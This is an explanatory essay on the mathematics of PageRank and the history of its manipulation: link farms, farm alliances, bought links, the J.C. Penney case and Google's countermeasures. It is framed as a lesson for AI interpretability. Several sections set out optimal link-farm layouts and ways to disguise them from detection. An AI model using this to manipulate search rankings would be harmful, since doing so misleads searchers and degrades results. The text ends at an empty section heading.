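# Why PageRank was gamed although its mathematics was public, and what that implies for AI interpretability

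## How PageRank works and what its authors predicted

PageRank is a method for scoring web pages by the links between them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed it at Stanford University in the late 1990s and built the Google search engine around it. A page scores highly if many other pages link to it, or if a few high-scoring pages do. Page and Brin published the rule, and mathematicians and computer scientists have since proved so much about it that it is now among the best-analysed algorithms in computing. Website owners manipulated it for profit throughout its public life.

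This history bears on AI interpretability, which is research that explains a trained model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. The rules inside a modern AI model come from a training process, not from engineers writing them line by line, and nobody can simply read them directly. Some researchers hope that enough interpretability could by itself make advanced models trustworthy. PageRank's designers understood their method from the start, in the way that interpretability researchers are still trying to understand AI models, and people gamed it anyway. Gaming a system means changing its inputs, without breaking into it, so that it gives a result its designers would reject. A site owner can game a search engine just by editing web pages, which anyone may do.

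### Links as a stand-in for quality

Brin and Page (1998) wrote in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine* that keyword matching returned too many poor results and that some advertisers tried to mislead search engines. They reported that in November 1997 only one of the top four commercial search engines listed its own search page among the top ten results for its own name. The web had also quickly become more commercial, with .com domains growing from 1.5 per cent of web servers in 1993 to over 60 per cent in 1997.

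Their remedy was to use judgements that other people had already made. Someone who links to a page presumably finds it valuable, as does a scholar who cites a paper. PageRank refines simple link counting by giving more weight to links from important pages and dividing each page's influence among all the links it carries. Brin and Page gave the example of a page whose only incoming link is from the home page of Yahoo, then a hand-edited directory of the web. Such a page is probably worth a look, because Yahoo would be unlikely to link to something bad or broken.

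The recursive idea in PageRank, that status depends on the status of one's admirers, is older than the web. *What is in PageRank?* (Rieder, 2012) traces its background to the 1930s, when the psychologist Jacob Moreno asked people in schools and factories whom they liked best and drew the answers as networks. Later researchers turned such drawings into matrices and used them to measure social standing.

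In all of these cases the number is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people care about. To find the good pages searchers want, the computer can only count links. Berkhin (2005), in *A Survey on PageRank Computing*, calls the assumption that good pages endorse good pages "not always true in practice", because good pages sometimes link to bad ones by mistake, sites favour their own pages, and spammers work steadily to exploit the assumption. Even without spammers, copyright warnings, disclaimers and heavily interlinked mailing-list archives get high scores, because thousands of pages link to them without meaning to praise them.

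### The random surfer and the equation

PageRank computes its scores from a directed graph, in which each page is a point and each hyperlink is an arrow from the page containing it to the page it opens. Brin and Page had maps of up to 518 million hyperlinks, and they could compute PageRank for 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

*PageRank beyond the Web* (Gleich, 2014) describes a surfer who moves over the graph at random, tossing a coin on each page. If the coin comes up heads, the surfer clicks one of the page's links, each with equal probability. If it comes up tails, the surfer jumps to a page chosen without regard to the current one. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends on it in the long run.

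The coin is biased. The probability of heads is the damping factor, c, usually 0.85, so the surfer jumps about once in every seven steps. Where the jumps land depends on the reset distribution, r, which gives each page its probability of being the landing place. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, write PageRank as a linear equation with equal jumps to all pages. With a general reset distribution in that place, the equation is

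p = cT'p + (1 − c)r

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the list of scores, one for each of the N pages on the web.
- c is the damping factor.
- T is a table with one row and one column per page. If page i has out(i) outgoing links and one of them leads to page j, the entry in row i and column j is 1/out(i). If i does not link to j, the entry is 0.
- T' is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying p by T' adds up, for each page, everything that other pages pass to it.
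- r is the reset distribution, a list of N probabilities that sum to one.

A page's score is therefore 85 per cent of the score passed to it by the pages that link to it, plus 15 per cent of its own entry in r, which it receives regardless of links.

Take a web of three pages. Page A links to B and C, page B links to C, and page C links to A. Let c be 0.85 and let the jumps fall equally on all three, so that each page receives 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.05 from jumps. Page A splits its score between two links and the other pages hand theirs over whole, which gives

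A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C

B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A/2

C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B)

The solution is A ≈ 0.388, B ≈ 0.215 and C ≈ 0.397. Page C has the highest score, with two incoming links. Page A has only one, but it scores almost as high because that link comes from C, which links to no other page. B also has a single incoming link, but it receives only half of the score A passes on.

Billions of simultaneous equations are too many to solve by substitution, so the usual method is to guess the scores, put the guess into the right-hand side of the equation, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. If each page starts with a score of one third, A's score is 0.333, 0.454, 0.351 and 0.395 over the first four rounds, and then settles towards 0.388.

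A surfer who lands on a page without outgoing links has nothing to click. Such pages are common. Berkhin reports that in a map of the web Yahoo collected in August 2004, the crawler had not yet visited more than 60 per cent of the pages, so their links were unknown, and about 14 per cent of the pages it had visited had no links. A common fix is to make the surfer always jump from such a page. *Ranking the Web Frontier* (Eiron, McCurley and Tomlin, 2004) lists several other fixes and treats PageRank as a family of variants rather than a single well-specified algorithm. The variants differ in the damping factor, the handling of these dead ends and, most importantly for gaming, the reset distribution.

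The founding paper contains two slips. Brin and Page describe the damping factor as the probability that the surfer gets bored, but their formula uses it as the probability that the surfer keeps clicking links. The formula also omits a division by the number of pages, so the scores add up to that number, although the paper says they add up to one. Neither slip changes how the formula ranks pages.

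### What the theorems cover

Without the jumps, the method can fail. Berkhin gives the smallest case, two pages that link only to each other. If a share of the surfers starts on one page and the rest start on the other, the two shares swap places at every step forever. On a larger graph, the surfer can enter a group of pages with no links out, and that group ends up with all the score.

A short proof shows that the jumps solve both problems. Suppose two different lists of scores satisfied the equation. Subtracting one from the other cancels the term (1 − c)r, so their difference equals c times T' applied to that difference. Multiplying by T' only moves amounts along links, so it cannot increase the total size of the difference, and multiplying by c then reduces it by at least 15 per cent. Only zero can equal something at most 85 per cent of its own size, so the two lists must be the same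 and the equation has exactly one solution.

The same reasoning shows that the repeated guessing works, because each round leaves at most 85 per cent of the previous error. Gleich states as a theorem that after k rounds starting from the reset distribution, the total error across all pages is at most 2c^k, regardless of the size of the web. Page and Brin, with their Stanford colleagues Rajeev Motwani and Terry Winograd, reported in 1998 that a computation over 322 million links settled to a reasonable tolerance in about 52 rounds. With c at 0.85, Gleich's bound puts the total error after 52 rounds below 0.0005.

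A value of c closer to one gives the links more weight and the jumps less, but it slows the computation. By Berkhin's estimate, an accuracy of one part in a thousand takes about 43 rounds when c is 0.85 and nearly 700 when it is 0.99.

This is formal understanding in a strong sense, because people know the exact rule and have proved general facts about its behaviour. Those facts hold for every possible web, including one to which a spammer has added a million worthless pages. The equation for that web still has exactly one solution, and the computation still converges to it at the same speed. No symbol in the equation stands for the quality of a page, so no theorem about the equation alone can guarantee that the high-scoring pages are good.

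### Uniform and personalised PageRank

Most of the argument about manipulation depends on the reset distribution. In uniform PageRank the surfer is equally likely to jump to any page, as in the example above. In personalised PageRank the surfer jumps only to one chosen page or a small chosen set. It is called personalised because the jumps can return to one reader's home page or bookmarks, which ranks the web from that reader's point of view. Eiron and colleagues found several proposals in the literature for where the surfer should jump: all pages, a set of trusted "seed sites", the top-level pages of all sites, or a personal set of favourites.

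If the surfer in the three-page web jumps only to A and the links stay the same, the scores become about 0.452 for A, 0.192 for B and 0.356 for C, so A overtakes C.

For gaming, the important difference between uniform and personalised PageRank is how they score a page that nobody links to. In both versions, that page's whole score is (1 − c) times its entry in r. Under uniform PageRank this is 0.15/N, which is tiny on a web of millions of pages, but the page gets it without any incoming links and can pass most of it on. Under personalised PageRank, a page outside the chosen set scores exactly zero if no chain of links from the set reaches it, so even a million such pages linking to the same target add nothing to its score. Somebody who can create many pages can therefore raise a target page's score under the uniform version. Spammers did this with link farms, groups of pages that one owner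 builds for that purpose.

### The forecast of 1998

In their 1998 Stanford paper *The PageRank Citation Ranking*, Page, Brin, Motwani and Winograd called personalised versions of PageRank, in which the surfer always returns to a single page, "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests". They reasoned that a page could get a high score only if one important page or many unimportant ones linked to it. At worst, they thought, someone might buy links on important sites, and they considered that risk well under control because the links would cost money. Brin and Page made the same point in their paper on the Google prototype, writing that restricting the jumps to one page or a group of pages "can make it nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system".

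The forecast that used the word "immune" applied only to the personalised versions of PageRank, so it would be unfair to call it a plain blunder. The same paper warned in its opening pages that a simple program can create huge numbers of web pages, and that any method counting replicable features of pages invites manipulation. It also discussed a compromise between the uniform and single-page versions, in which the surfer can jump to the top-level page of any web server, and conceded that people could manipulate this compromise by setting up many servers that all point to one site. *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) later proved a version of the immunity claim for personalised PageRank with a trustworthy starting page.

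One of the forecast's two weaknesses was that it did not cover uniform PageRank, the version its authors used in most of their experiments. For uniform PageRank, the argument about winning over "a lot of unimportant pages" gives little reassurance, because a spammer can simply create those pages. The argument has force for personalised PageRank because the unimportant pages must already have some score to pass on, and that score must have come through links that lead back to the chosen starting page.

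The remark about money is also weak. A price deters a buyer only if it exceeds what the buyer expects to gain, and the paper estimated neither figure. That was perhaps natural in 1998, when a high position in Google was not yet worth much to anyone. But the gain from a high position depends on how many people use the search engine, so the better PageRank worked, the more a link was worth buying. The mathematics of the random surfer does not include these incentives. A claim of immunity needs an attacker model, which states what an adversary can do, what it would cost, and what counts as success. The 1998 paper sketched part of one in two or three sentences of ordinary prose. According to Farach-Colton and colleagues, the later literature on ranking also discussed resistance to spam either intuitively or for particular attacks, and they offered a general definition as one of their main contributions.

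### Google was never PageRank alone

Google's results are only indirect evidence about PageRank, because the search engine combined it with other signals from the beginning. The 1998 prototype recorded each word's position on the page, approximate font size and capitalization. It also associated the text of each link with the page the link pointed to, so a page could appear in results for a search term that its own text didn't contain. Its index held over 259 million of these link texts from a crawl of 24 million pages.

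By 2005 search engines were combining PageRank with other features through proprietary formulas, and Berkhin notes that no public statistics showed how much it counted. Google's current guide to its ranking systems describes many factors and signals, including several AI systems. It lists PageRank as still part of the core ranking but says that its workings have "evolved a lot" since the launch. The 1998 papers describe several possible reset distributions but do not establish which one the live engine used in later years. So when a bad page rises to the top of Google, the cause may be PageRank, another signal or the way the signals are combined. The clearest evidence about PageRank itself comes from theorems and from experiments in which researchers computed the scores themselves.

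### Three meanings of "transparent"

People who call PageRank transparent may mean that its rule is published, that its designers understand it, or that outsiders can see how to exploit it. These properties often occur together and are easy to confuse.

The rule is public. Rieder bases his study on two academic papers and two US patents, and observes that the patents describe earlier work more fully than the papers do. Brin and Page complained that search technology had remained "largely a black art" because companies published so few technical details, and they wanted to move it into the academic world. They published the PageRank equation and the design of a prototype, but the formula the commercial engine uses to weigh its signals stayed private.

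PageRank's designers understood it within limits. They knew how score flows along links and could explain why a page had its score. But the equation doesn't include website owners, so they couldn't use it to predict how owners would behave once links were bought and sold. Interpretability research aims to give developers this kind of understanding of AI models, which they don't get from building them. If it succeeded, they would understand their models roughly as well as Page and Brin understood PageRank in 1998, and probably somewhat less well, because a trained network has no underlying four-symbol equation.

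An outsider can exploit a system without fully understanding it. They need only one practical change to the inputs that reliably moves the output in the desired direction, and they can often find it by trial and error. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina considered whether their analysis of spam structures would help spammers, and concluded from experience that spammers already used all of these techniques widely. A published rule does save the outsider some guessing, since anyone who reads the PageRank equation can see that more incoming links are better and that links from high-scoring pages are better still.

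Google succeeded early on because links were harder to fake than words. According to the textbook chapter *Link Analysis*, Google was the first search engine to defeat the spammers who had made search almost useless. Once PageRank became an essential technique, spammers switched from faking words to faking links.

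## Link farms: manufacturing PageRank from worthless pages

Uniform PageRank gives every page, whatever its quality, a minimum score of (1 − c)/N, or 0.15/N, which is 15 per cent of the average. Link farms exploit this minimum by collecting these small scores from many worthless pages and sending them to one target page.

### Why new pages carry rank

Suppose a spammer publishes a new page that links only to the target. The new page has a score of 0.15/N, and 85 per cent of that passes through the link, adding 0.1275/N to the target's score. A thousand such pages add 127.5/N. The new pages also increase N, which lowers every page's score, but this effect is negligible on a web of billions of pages.

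Ricardo Baeza-Yates, Carlos Castillo and Vicente López derived the same sum in a 2005 paper for the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval (AIRWeb). They treated creating such pages as a sybil attack, in which someone gains influence in a system by creating many false identities.

The minimum score matters more because pages are cheap. According to the survey *Adversarial Web Search*, a new page costs almost nothing and a domain name costs a few dollars. Software can also write the pages. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005) describes a handful of German servers that stitched together a large number of spam pages from grammatical sentences in a large collection. Spammers could have earned $4.5 billion in 2004 if they had completely fooled every search engine on every commercially viable query, according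 to an estimate by Amit Singhal of Google that András Benczúr and colleagues cite in the same AIRWeb volume.

On the real web, the surfer also jumps more often than the damping factor alone would cause, because many pages are dead ends from which it has to jump. Eiron and colleagues routed all the jumps in their calculation through one imaginary page. That page had a weight of 0.82 in a ranking of 100 million web pages, but only 0.17 in a ranking of whole hosts, where dead ends are rarer. Every page in a farm gets an equal share of these jumps.

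### The best farm for one target

In 2005 Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina worked out how a spammer should arrange the links. Their model has one target page, which the spammer wants searchers to find, and k boosting pages, which exist only to raise the target's score. Hosting, domain names and the spammer's time limit k. The spammer may also have planted links on other people's pages, such as in blog comments or on an unmoderated bulletin board. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call these hijacked links, and they call the score that arrives through them the leakage, λ.

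In the best farm, the target's score is

p0 = [cλ + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N] / (1 − c²)

The numerator adds up what reaches the target from outside and from jumps: the leakage, the shares of the k boosting pages, and the target's own share. The denominator comes from the target's links back to its boosting pages. A surfer on the target follows a link with probability 0.85 and lands on a boosting page, whose only link leads back, so the surfer returns two steps later with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Each arrival at the target therefore produces 1/(1 − 0.7225), or about 3.6, visits on average.

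With 1,000 boosting pages and no hijacked links, a target that doesn't link back to the boosting pages scores 0.15 × 851/N, or about 128/N. If it does link back, it scores about 460/N, or about 460 times the average, even though the spammer has added no pages and won no outside links.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved, within their model, that a farm gives the target its highest possible score if and only if it meets four conditions:

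- Every boosting page links to the target and to nothing else. A second link would halve what the target gets from that page.
- Boosting pages do not link to each other. Each extra step on the way to the target gives the surfer another 15 per cent chance of jumping away.
- The target links to one or more boosting pages and to nothing outside the farm. One boosting page serves as well as a thousand, because each of them hands everything straight back.
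- All hijacked links lead to the target, since a detour through a boosting page would again cost 15 per cent.

The links back also let a search engine's crawler, which discovers pages by following links, find the whole farm once it has reached the target. A spammer who leaves these links out has to lead the crawler to the boosting pages some other way, for instance by giving each page its own domain name or pointing some of the hijacked links at the boosting pages.

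Another of their theorems implies that a leakage of λ from hijacked links raises the target's score as much as λN/(1 − c) extra boosting pages. If a page with 1,000 times the average score has 100 links and one of them leads to the target, λ is 10/N and that link is equivalent to about 67 boosting pages.

Du, Shi and Zhao found a mistake in the optimality proof two years later, in *Using Spam Farm to Boost PageRank* (2007). The proof treats the leakage as fixed, but the leakage depends on how many links the spammer plants on each hijacked page and on where the farm's own links lead. Their counterexample is a web of six pages, with one target, two boosting pages and one hijacked page that links only to the target. This farm meets all four conditions, and the target scores 0.4223. Adding a link from the hijacked page to a boosting page breaks the fourth condition but raises the target's score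 to 0.4245.

A larger case shows why extra links can help. Suppose a hijacked page has nine ordinary links and one to the target, so the target gets a tenth of what the page passes on. If the spammer adds a link to a boosting page, the target gets one eleventh directly and 85 per cent of another eleventh through the boosting page, nearly 17 per cent in all. The extra link's share comes mostly from the pages that the nine ordinary links point to.

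Du and colleagues proved a corrected theorem under assumptions about the web that they considered realistic. In the best farm, hijacked pages link to the target and to all the boosting pages, while the advice about the farm's own pages hardly changes. Their proof uses the average number of steps the surfer takes to return to a page, which is exactly one divided by that page's PageRank, so the best farm is the one that brings the surfer back to the target soonest on average.

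### Alliances between farms

Two spammers can raise both their targets' scores by linking the targets to each other and removing the targets' links to their own boosting pages. With 1,000 boosting pages each, both targets then score about 851/N, compared with 460/N alone. The Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina conference slides describe this as a 6.7-fold increase, which is correct relative to a target that links to nothing. If all the boosting pages link to both targets instead, each target gets the average of the two original scores, so the smaller farm gains what the larger one loses. The result is the same if the targets link to each other but keep the links to their own boosting pages.

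The gain comes from the farm's own pages, not from the rest of the web. A closed farm with no incoming links has a fixed total PageRank, because what it receives from jumps must equal what it loses when surfers jump away. For a farm of 1,001 pages the total is 1,001/N, and the spammer can only choose how to divide it among them.

| Arrangement, with 1,000 boosting pages per farm | Target | Boosting pages together | Whole farm |
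|---|---|---|---|
| Target links to nothing | 128/N | 150/N | 278/N |
| Target links back to boosting pages | 460/N | 541/N | 1,001/N |
| Two targets link only to each other | 851/N | 150/N | 1,001/N |

A target that links to nothing wastes most of the available score. Linking back to the boosting pages keeps the score inside the farm but leaves more than half of it on those pages, which nobody is meant to visit. In the alliance, each target passes its score to the other target instead, and each boosting page falls to the minimum score of 0.15/N. Two farms of this size therefore cannot raise their targets' combined score any further.

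A single spammer can use the same trick. If all 2,000 boosting pages linked to one target, that page would score about 919/N. If they supported two allied targets instead, each would score 851/N, so promoting a second page lowers the first page's score only slightly.

An alliance of two farms is always stable, but in a larger one a member may do better alone. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina compared two ways of connecting the targets of ten farms, which ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 boosting pages. When every target links to every other, all ten gain PageRank. By their formulas, the smallest farm's target rises from about 460/N to 4,150/N and the largest's from about 4,600/N to 5,200/N. When the targets form a ring, each linking to the next, the largest gets only about 4,320/N, which is less than it would have alone. Its owner might then leave, or charge the others for staying.

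Baeza-Yates and colleagues studied groups in which every member wants to rise. They proved that collusion can multiply a group's total score by at most 1/(1 − c), or about 6.7, and that groups that already have high scores gain much less. Using a 2004 map of 310,486 Spanish sites, they calculated how 242 sites that a certifying agency had listed for their quality would rank if they linked to one another. On a scale where 1 is the top of the ranking, the group's average position was 0.77 with its existing links. It rose to 0.93 if the sites formed a ring and to 0.99 if every site linked to every other. Adding only 5 per cent of the possible links, about ten per site, raised it to 0.985.

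### Farms on the real web

Most of the evidence comes from crawls made in 2003 and 2004. The most direct evidence is from Eiron and colleagues at IBM, who computed PageRank for the first 100 million pages of a larger crawl and published the results in May 2004. Of the 20 highest-scoring pages, 11 were pornographic, and all 11 appeared to have used the same method. Their owners had created many addresses that all linked to a single page, sometimes through trees of intermediate pages that concentrated the score in stages. When the researchers let the surfer jump only to two trusted sites, no pornography appeared in the top 1,000, which strongly suggests that the uniform jumps were responsible.

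They also ranked whole hosts instead of pages, which makes extra pages on one host useless. The results were cleaner, but 14 of the top 100 host names still looked questionable. One pornography company had 1,442,013 host names under a single domain, and the researchers could see no reason for this except to manipulate host rankings.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina searched for link farms in the August 2003 index of the search engine AltaVista, which covered 31 million sites. Their method picked out 25,000 sites, about 95 per cent of which were targets of very large farms. They looked only for the largest farms, so the count is a minimum. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork had come across farms in 2004 by counting links, as they described in *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*. Far more pages than expected had exactly the same number of links, and the vast majority of these pages were machine-made spam.

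The largest map of farm structure came from Japan, in *A Large-Scale Study of Link Spam Detection by Graph Algorithms* by Saito, Toyoda and colleagues (2007). They condensed a May 2004 crawl of 96 million pages into 5.8 million sites with 283 million links, then looked for groups in which a surfer can get from any site to any other by following links. The largest group, with 1.8 million sites, was the core of the web. They found 551 other groups of more than 100 sites, containing about 571,000 sites altogether. They inspected 550 of these sites by hand and classed 527 as spam and the other 23 as suspicious.

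Saito and colleagues identified these groups with the optimal farms of the 2005 theory, because links led from the core into the groups but not back out. The groups match the theory only partly. More than half of them contained over half of all possible links between their sites, whereas boosting pages in the optimal single-target farm do not link to each other. The dense groups look more like alliances with many targets. The method would also have missed simple farms, because the map left out sites with fewer than three incoming links from other sites, and a plain boosting page may have none.

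*Link Spam Target Detection Using Page Farms* (2009) still described the farm model as "a conceptual notion" and said that no known study showed exactly what a farm looks like in practice. This slightly understates the Japanese work, but the large surveys did count spam sites rather than trace individual farms page by page. They show that farms were common and that some reached the very top of a PageRank ranking, but not how closely spammers followed the optimal design.

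### Practice came before theory

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina saw their contribution as formalizing the structures, measuring their effect and comparing them. They remarked that spammers already used these techniques but gave no figures. The dates support this remark for the basic farm. The farms in the AltaVista index predate the theorems by about two years, and Eiron and colleagues described trees of boosting pages a year before anyone proved that a flat arrangement is better.

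Some site owners were following the mathematics too. On the forum WebmasterWorld, mil2k (2003) passed on an explanation of a technical paper about PageRank's second eigenvalue, which determines how fast the computation settles. According to the explanation, Google could use this mathematics to find "rank hoarding", meaning groups of pages with incoming links but no outgoing ones. Whether or not Google did so, people in the trade were discussing closed farms, and the risk of getting caught with one, two years before such farms were proved best.

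So the theorems provided exact quantities, such as the factor of 3.6 for linking back and the limit on what an alliance can gain, but spammers did not learn to build farms from them.

### Disguised farms

Search Engine Roundtable's trade article *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* (2005) objected that good link spammers "do not interconnect pages, at least not nowadays". It said they got links from as many pages as possible, without caring much whether those pages had high PageRank. The writer admitted to having stopped reading the link spam alliances paper after the introduction.

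The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because the boosting pages in the best farm don't link to each other either. It does apply to the links back from the target and the links between allied targets, which a search engine can look for. A spammer who leaves out the links back needs about 3,600 boosting pages to get the score that 1,000 would have given with them. When pages cost almost nothing, the extra pages may be worthwhile if they make the farm harder to spot. The second objection fits the theory fairly well, since enough weak links can add up to as much as one strong link.

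Later mathematics supported the practitioners in one respect. *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs* (Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail, 2011), which extended a 2005 workshop paper, studied attackers who control their own links but not the target's. It proved that each attacker should link only to the target. This maximizes both the target's score and its position in the ranking. The result for position needs a separate proof because an attack might push another page above the target.

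They also compared several arrangements on a small web containing only the attackers and the target. By their formulas, 1,000 attackers that link only to the target multiply its score by 851. If the attackers also link to each other in a ring, the factor is 740. If every attacker links to every other, it is only 6.6, because almost all the score circulates among the attackers. (Complete linking worked well for the Spanish sites because the aim there was to raise the whole group.) The best attack therefore has no links between the attackers, so they look like unrelated pages that happen to link to the same target. This would make it hard for a search engine to prove that they were working together.

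A farm whose target has thousands of incoming links from pages with no other links is still conspicuous. Du and colleagues worked out how a spammer can make the farm less conspicuous with little loss to the target's score. If half of the 1,000 boosting pages must not link to the target, they should link to boosting pages that do, and the target's score then falls from 460/N to about 426/N. If the target has to link to 20 respectable outside pages to look normal, it should also link to all of its boosting pages, so that the outside pages get only a small part of its score. The target then scores about 438/N, compared with about 132/N if it links back to only one boosting page.

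Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina showed that an irregular farm has the same effect as some number of simple boosting pages. For example, if two pages link to a third and the third links to the target, the three together have the same effect as 2 × 0.85 + 1 = 2.7 boosting pages. A spammer can therefore vary the layout a good deal while losing only a modest amount of score.

Some disguises need more information than a spammer is likely to have. Adalı and colleagues proved that if none of the attackers may link to the target, they should all link to one well-chosen intermediate page, but finding the best one requires a map of the whole web. They left open whether a spammer could find a nearly optimal disguise by looking only at the pages around the target. Du and colleagues thought hijacked pages deserved more attention, because their varied content and many domains make them harder to detect than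 pages a spammer has made. By 2007 some site owners were auctioning links, so spammers no longer had to sneak them onto such pages.

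## Bought links and Google bombs: manipulation through genuine sites

Some manipulators got links from existing websites, either by paying the owners or by recruiting them for a prank, so they didn't need a link farm.

### The price of a link

In 1998, Page and his colleagues expected the cost of links on important sites to keep this kind of manipulation under control. That expectation mattered because bought links work against personalised PageRank as well as the uniform version. A bought link can sit on a page that a surfer starting from trusted sites visits often, and it passes on score that the page earned honestly. The PageRank equation treats it like any other link, regardless of why the owner added it.

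A page with score p and n links passes 0.85p/n through each link, so a buyer should pay more for a link the higher the page's score and the fewer its links. Anyone can count a page's links, but calculating its score requires data on links across the web, which few buyers had. Google provided approximate scores for free through the Google Toolbar, a browser add-on released in December 2000 that displayed a PageRank score from 0 to 10 for whatever page the user had open.

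Sellers soon used this score to set prices. In 2002 an Oklahoma company, Search King, started a network that placed clients' links on other people's sites, and it based its fees partly on those sites' PageRank. Google cut the displayed score of Search King's own site from 8 to 4, and the company sued. A federal court dismissed the case, *Search King v. Google Technology*, in May 2003, ruling that the scores were opinions protected by the First Amendment. Sellers continued to describe links by their PageRank score. Matt Cutts, the engineer who led Google's work against web spam, responded to a report that Google itself was "selling PageRank 7 links". The links were in a directory of Google's business partners, and Cutts said in *misc bits* that he had arranged for them to carry no PageRank benefit. Google stopped showing the public score in 2016.

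The 1998 argument was based on what a buyer would pay for a link and left out the seller, who loses almost nothing by adding one. A new link slightly reduces the score that the page's other links pass on, and it hardly affects the page's own score. A site owner can therefore profit even at a very low price, and a buyer can shop around among millions of owners.

### The J.C. Penney links

On 4 February, Weintraub (2011) asked in *What ever happened to PageRank?* how spam could reach the top of Google. He reasoned that news organisations and company websites do not link to spam and that "only spam links to spam", so PageRank ought to stop it from the start. Eight days later the New York Times published David Segal's *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search*, which described a large, respectable company benefiting from links that somebody had apparently paid for.

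For months, including the Christmas season of 2010, the website of the American department store chain J.C. Penney ranked at or near the top of Google's unpaid results for "dresses", "bedding", "area rugs" and dozens of other searches. It even ranked above Samsonite's own site for "Samsonite carry on luggage".

The Times asked Doug Pierce, a search specialist at the New York firm Blue Fountain Media, to find out why. Pierce found 2,015 pages containing phrases such as "evening dresses" or "little black dress" that linked straight to Penney's page for dresses. Most of the sites had nothing to do with clothing. One was about nuclear engineering, another about casinos and another about property in Bulgaria. Many looked neglected, and some could only loosely be called genuine, but Penney had not built them itself.

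Segal took the findings to Google, where Cutts confirmed that the links broke the company's rules. A change to Google's ranking software had already begun to lower Penney's positions. On the evening of Wednesday 9 February, Google staff also demoted Penney's site by hand, which the company calls manual action.

| Search | Penney's position before | Penney's position after |
|---|---|---|
| "Samsonite carry on luggage" | 1 (9 February, 7 p.m.) | 71 (two hours later) |
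| "living room furniture" | 1 (9 February, 7 p.m.) | 68 (two hours later) |
| Average of 59 searches | 1.3 (1 February) | 52 (10 February) |

Google had caught violations connected with Penney's site three times before, most recently in November 2010, and had not gone back to check. Cutts said his team had missed the latest links, which had been in place for three to four months. Penney said it had not authorised the links or known about them, and it dismissed its search consultants, SearchDex. Segal did not establish who had paid for the links, or how much.

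His figures do give an idea of what the links could be worth. Google estimated that people in the United States searched for "dresses" 11.1 million times a month, and a study by the advertising firm Chitika had found that the first result received about 34 per cent of the traffic. That comes to roughly 3.8 million visits a month. If each of the 2,015 links cost $100 a month, which is a generous assumption, the whole set would have cost about $200,000 a month, or five cents a visit, without counting visits from other searches. According to a Google document that Advertising Age had obtained, Penney was spending $2.46 million a month on search advertisements. Penney replied that unpaid search results brought in only 7 per cent of its site's traffic, and it would have had some of those visitors without the links. Even so, the links would have to cost many times more to put off a large retailer.

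The forecast about cost was wrong because it rested on a bad guess about the price of a link and the profit from a high position. Correcting that guess would have required studying the market. The equation worked as PageRank's designers intended, moving score along the new links.

In *A Bully By Any Other Name*, Kun calls PageRank an "honest algorithm", one that ranks pages properly only while their owners are not competing for rank.

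### Google's rules, tags and penalties

The graph of links does not record why anyone made a link, so Google wrote rules about motive. It defines link spam as links created "primarily for the purpose of manipulating search rankings". This includes exchanging money, goods or services for links to affect ranking, and sending someone a free product in return for a review with a link. Google allows paid links, because advertising and sponsorship are a normal part of the web, but the site must mark them with a "nofollow" or "sponsored" tag so that they pass on no credit.

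Google introduced the nofollow tag in *Preventing comment spam* (18 January 2005), originally to deal with links that strangers leave in blog comments and guestbooks. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel explained in the 2005 AIRWeb volume that such links attracted spammers because they needed only a simple program to post comments on random blogs, and the links benefited from the fairly high standing of many blogs. Blog software could now tag every link in a comment automatically, and Google would ignore those links when ranking sites. The makers of WordPress, LiveJournal and other blogging systems signed up at once, and Yahoo and MSN Search also supported the tag.

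Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, welcomed the tag as a way of "fighting the economics of comment spam", but relayed a prediction that spammers would keep posting in the hope of hitting an undefended site. They did, and Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* describes how even Google's blog for site owners filled up with off-topic and spammy comments. This shows that removing the reward does little to discourage an attack that takes almost no effort. The tag may still have protected the rankings, since a comment can be worthless to the spammer and still be a nuisance to the blog.

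Nofollow is much weaker against paid links than against comment spam. Bloggers want the tag on spam links because spammers post them without permission, but a site owner who sells a link has been paid to leave the tag off. The tag works on paid links only if sellers disclose them and so remove the ranking benefit they are selling, and Google has to find the sellers who don't.

Its best-known attempt to do so automatically was Penguin. In Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (24 April 2012), Cutts announced a change that would lower the rankings of sites Google believed were breaking its guidelines. One of his examples was a page of text that software had reworded until it made no sense, with links unrelated to its subject. He expected regular users might notice a difference in about 3.1 per cent of searches in English, about 3 per cent in German, Chinese and Arabic, and 5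 per cent in Polish, where spam was heavier. The first version of Panda, an earlier change that favoured higher-quality sites, had significantly affected about 12 per cent of searches.

According to Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin Update 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* (2012), Penguin seems to have mainly affected sites with too many poor incoming links. The article also reports Cutts's explanation that replacing one of the top five results would count more towards a noticeable change than replacing the tenth. Percentages like the 0.3% in the title measure how widely Penguin altered the results, not how much link spam it caught or how many of the sites it demoted deserved it.

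With penalties, a site that paid for links also risked losing its search position altogether, as Penney had. Google's *A reminder on qualifying links and our link spam update* (2021) stated that two decades of improvements had greatly reduced the effectiveness of link spam, though it gave no figures. It also announced another change, because sites were still building such links on purpose. Links are still being sold, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Reminder* describes sellers who emailed Danny Sullivan, then Google's public contact on search, to offer "undetectable" links, with examples. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Why Google Seems To Not Penalize Sites After Paid Backlink Reports*, a Google employee explained that the company uses site owners' reports of bought links to improve its software and doesn't act on each one separately.

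Manipulators can also acquire a good site's standing without buying a link from it. Google now has rules against buying an expired domain name for its old reputation. Google's example is casino material on a former elementary school's site. Other rules cover outside firms that publish on a well-regarded site mainly to benefit from its ranking, such as a page of "best casinos" on a medical site. When it is unclear whether a firm is doing this, Google's staff examine the design, authorship and editorial control of the pages, so the decision involves much more than counting links.

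### Links that are not endorsements

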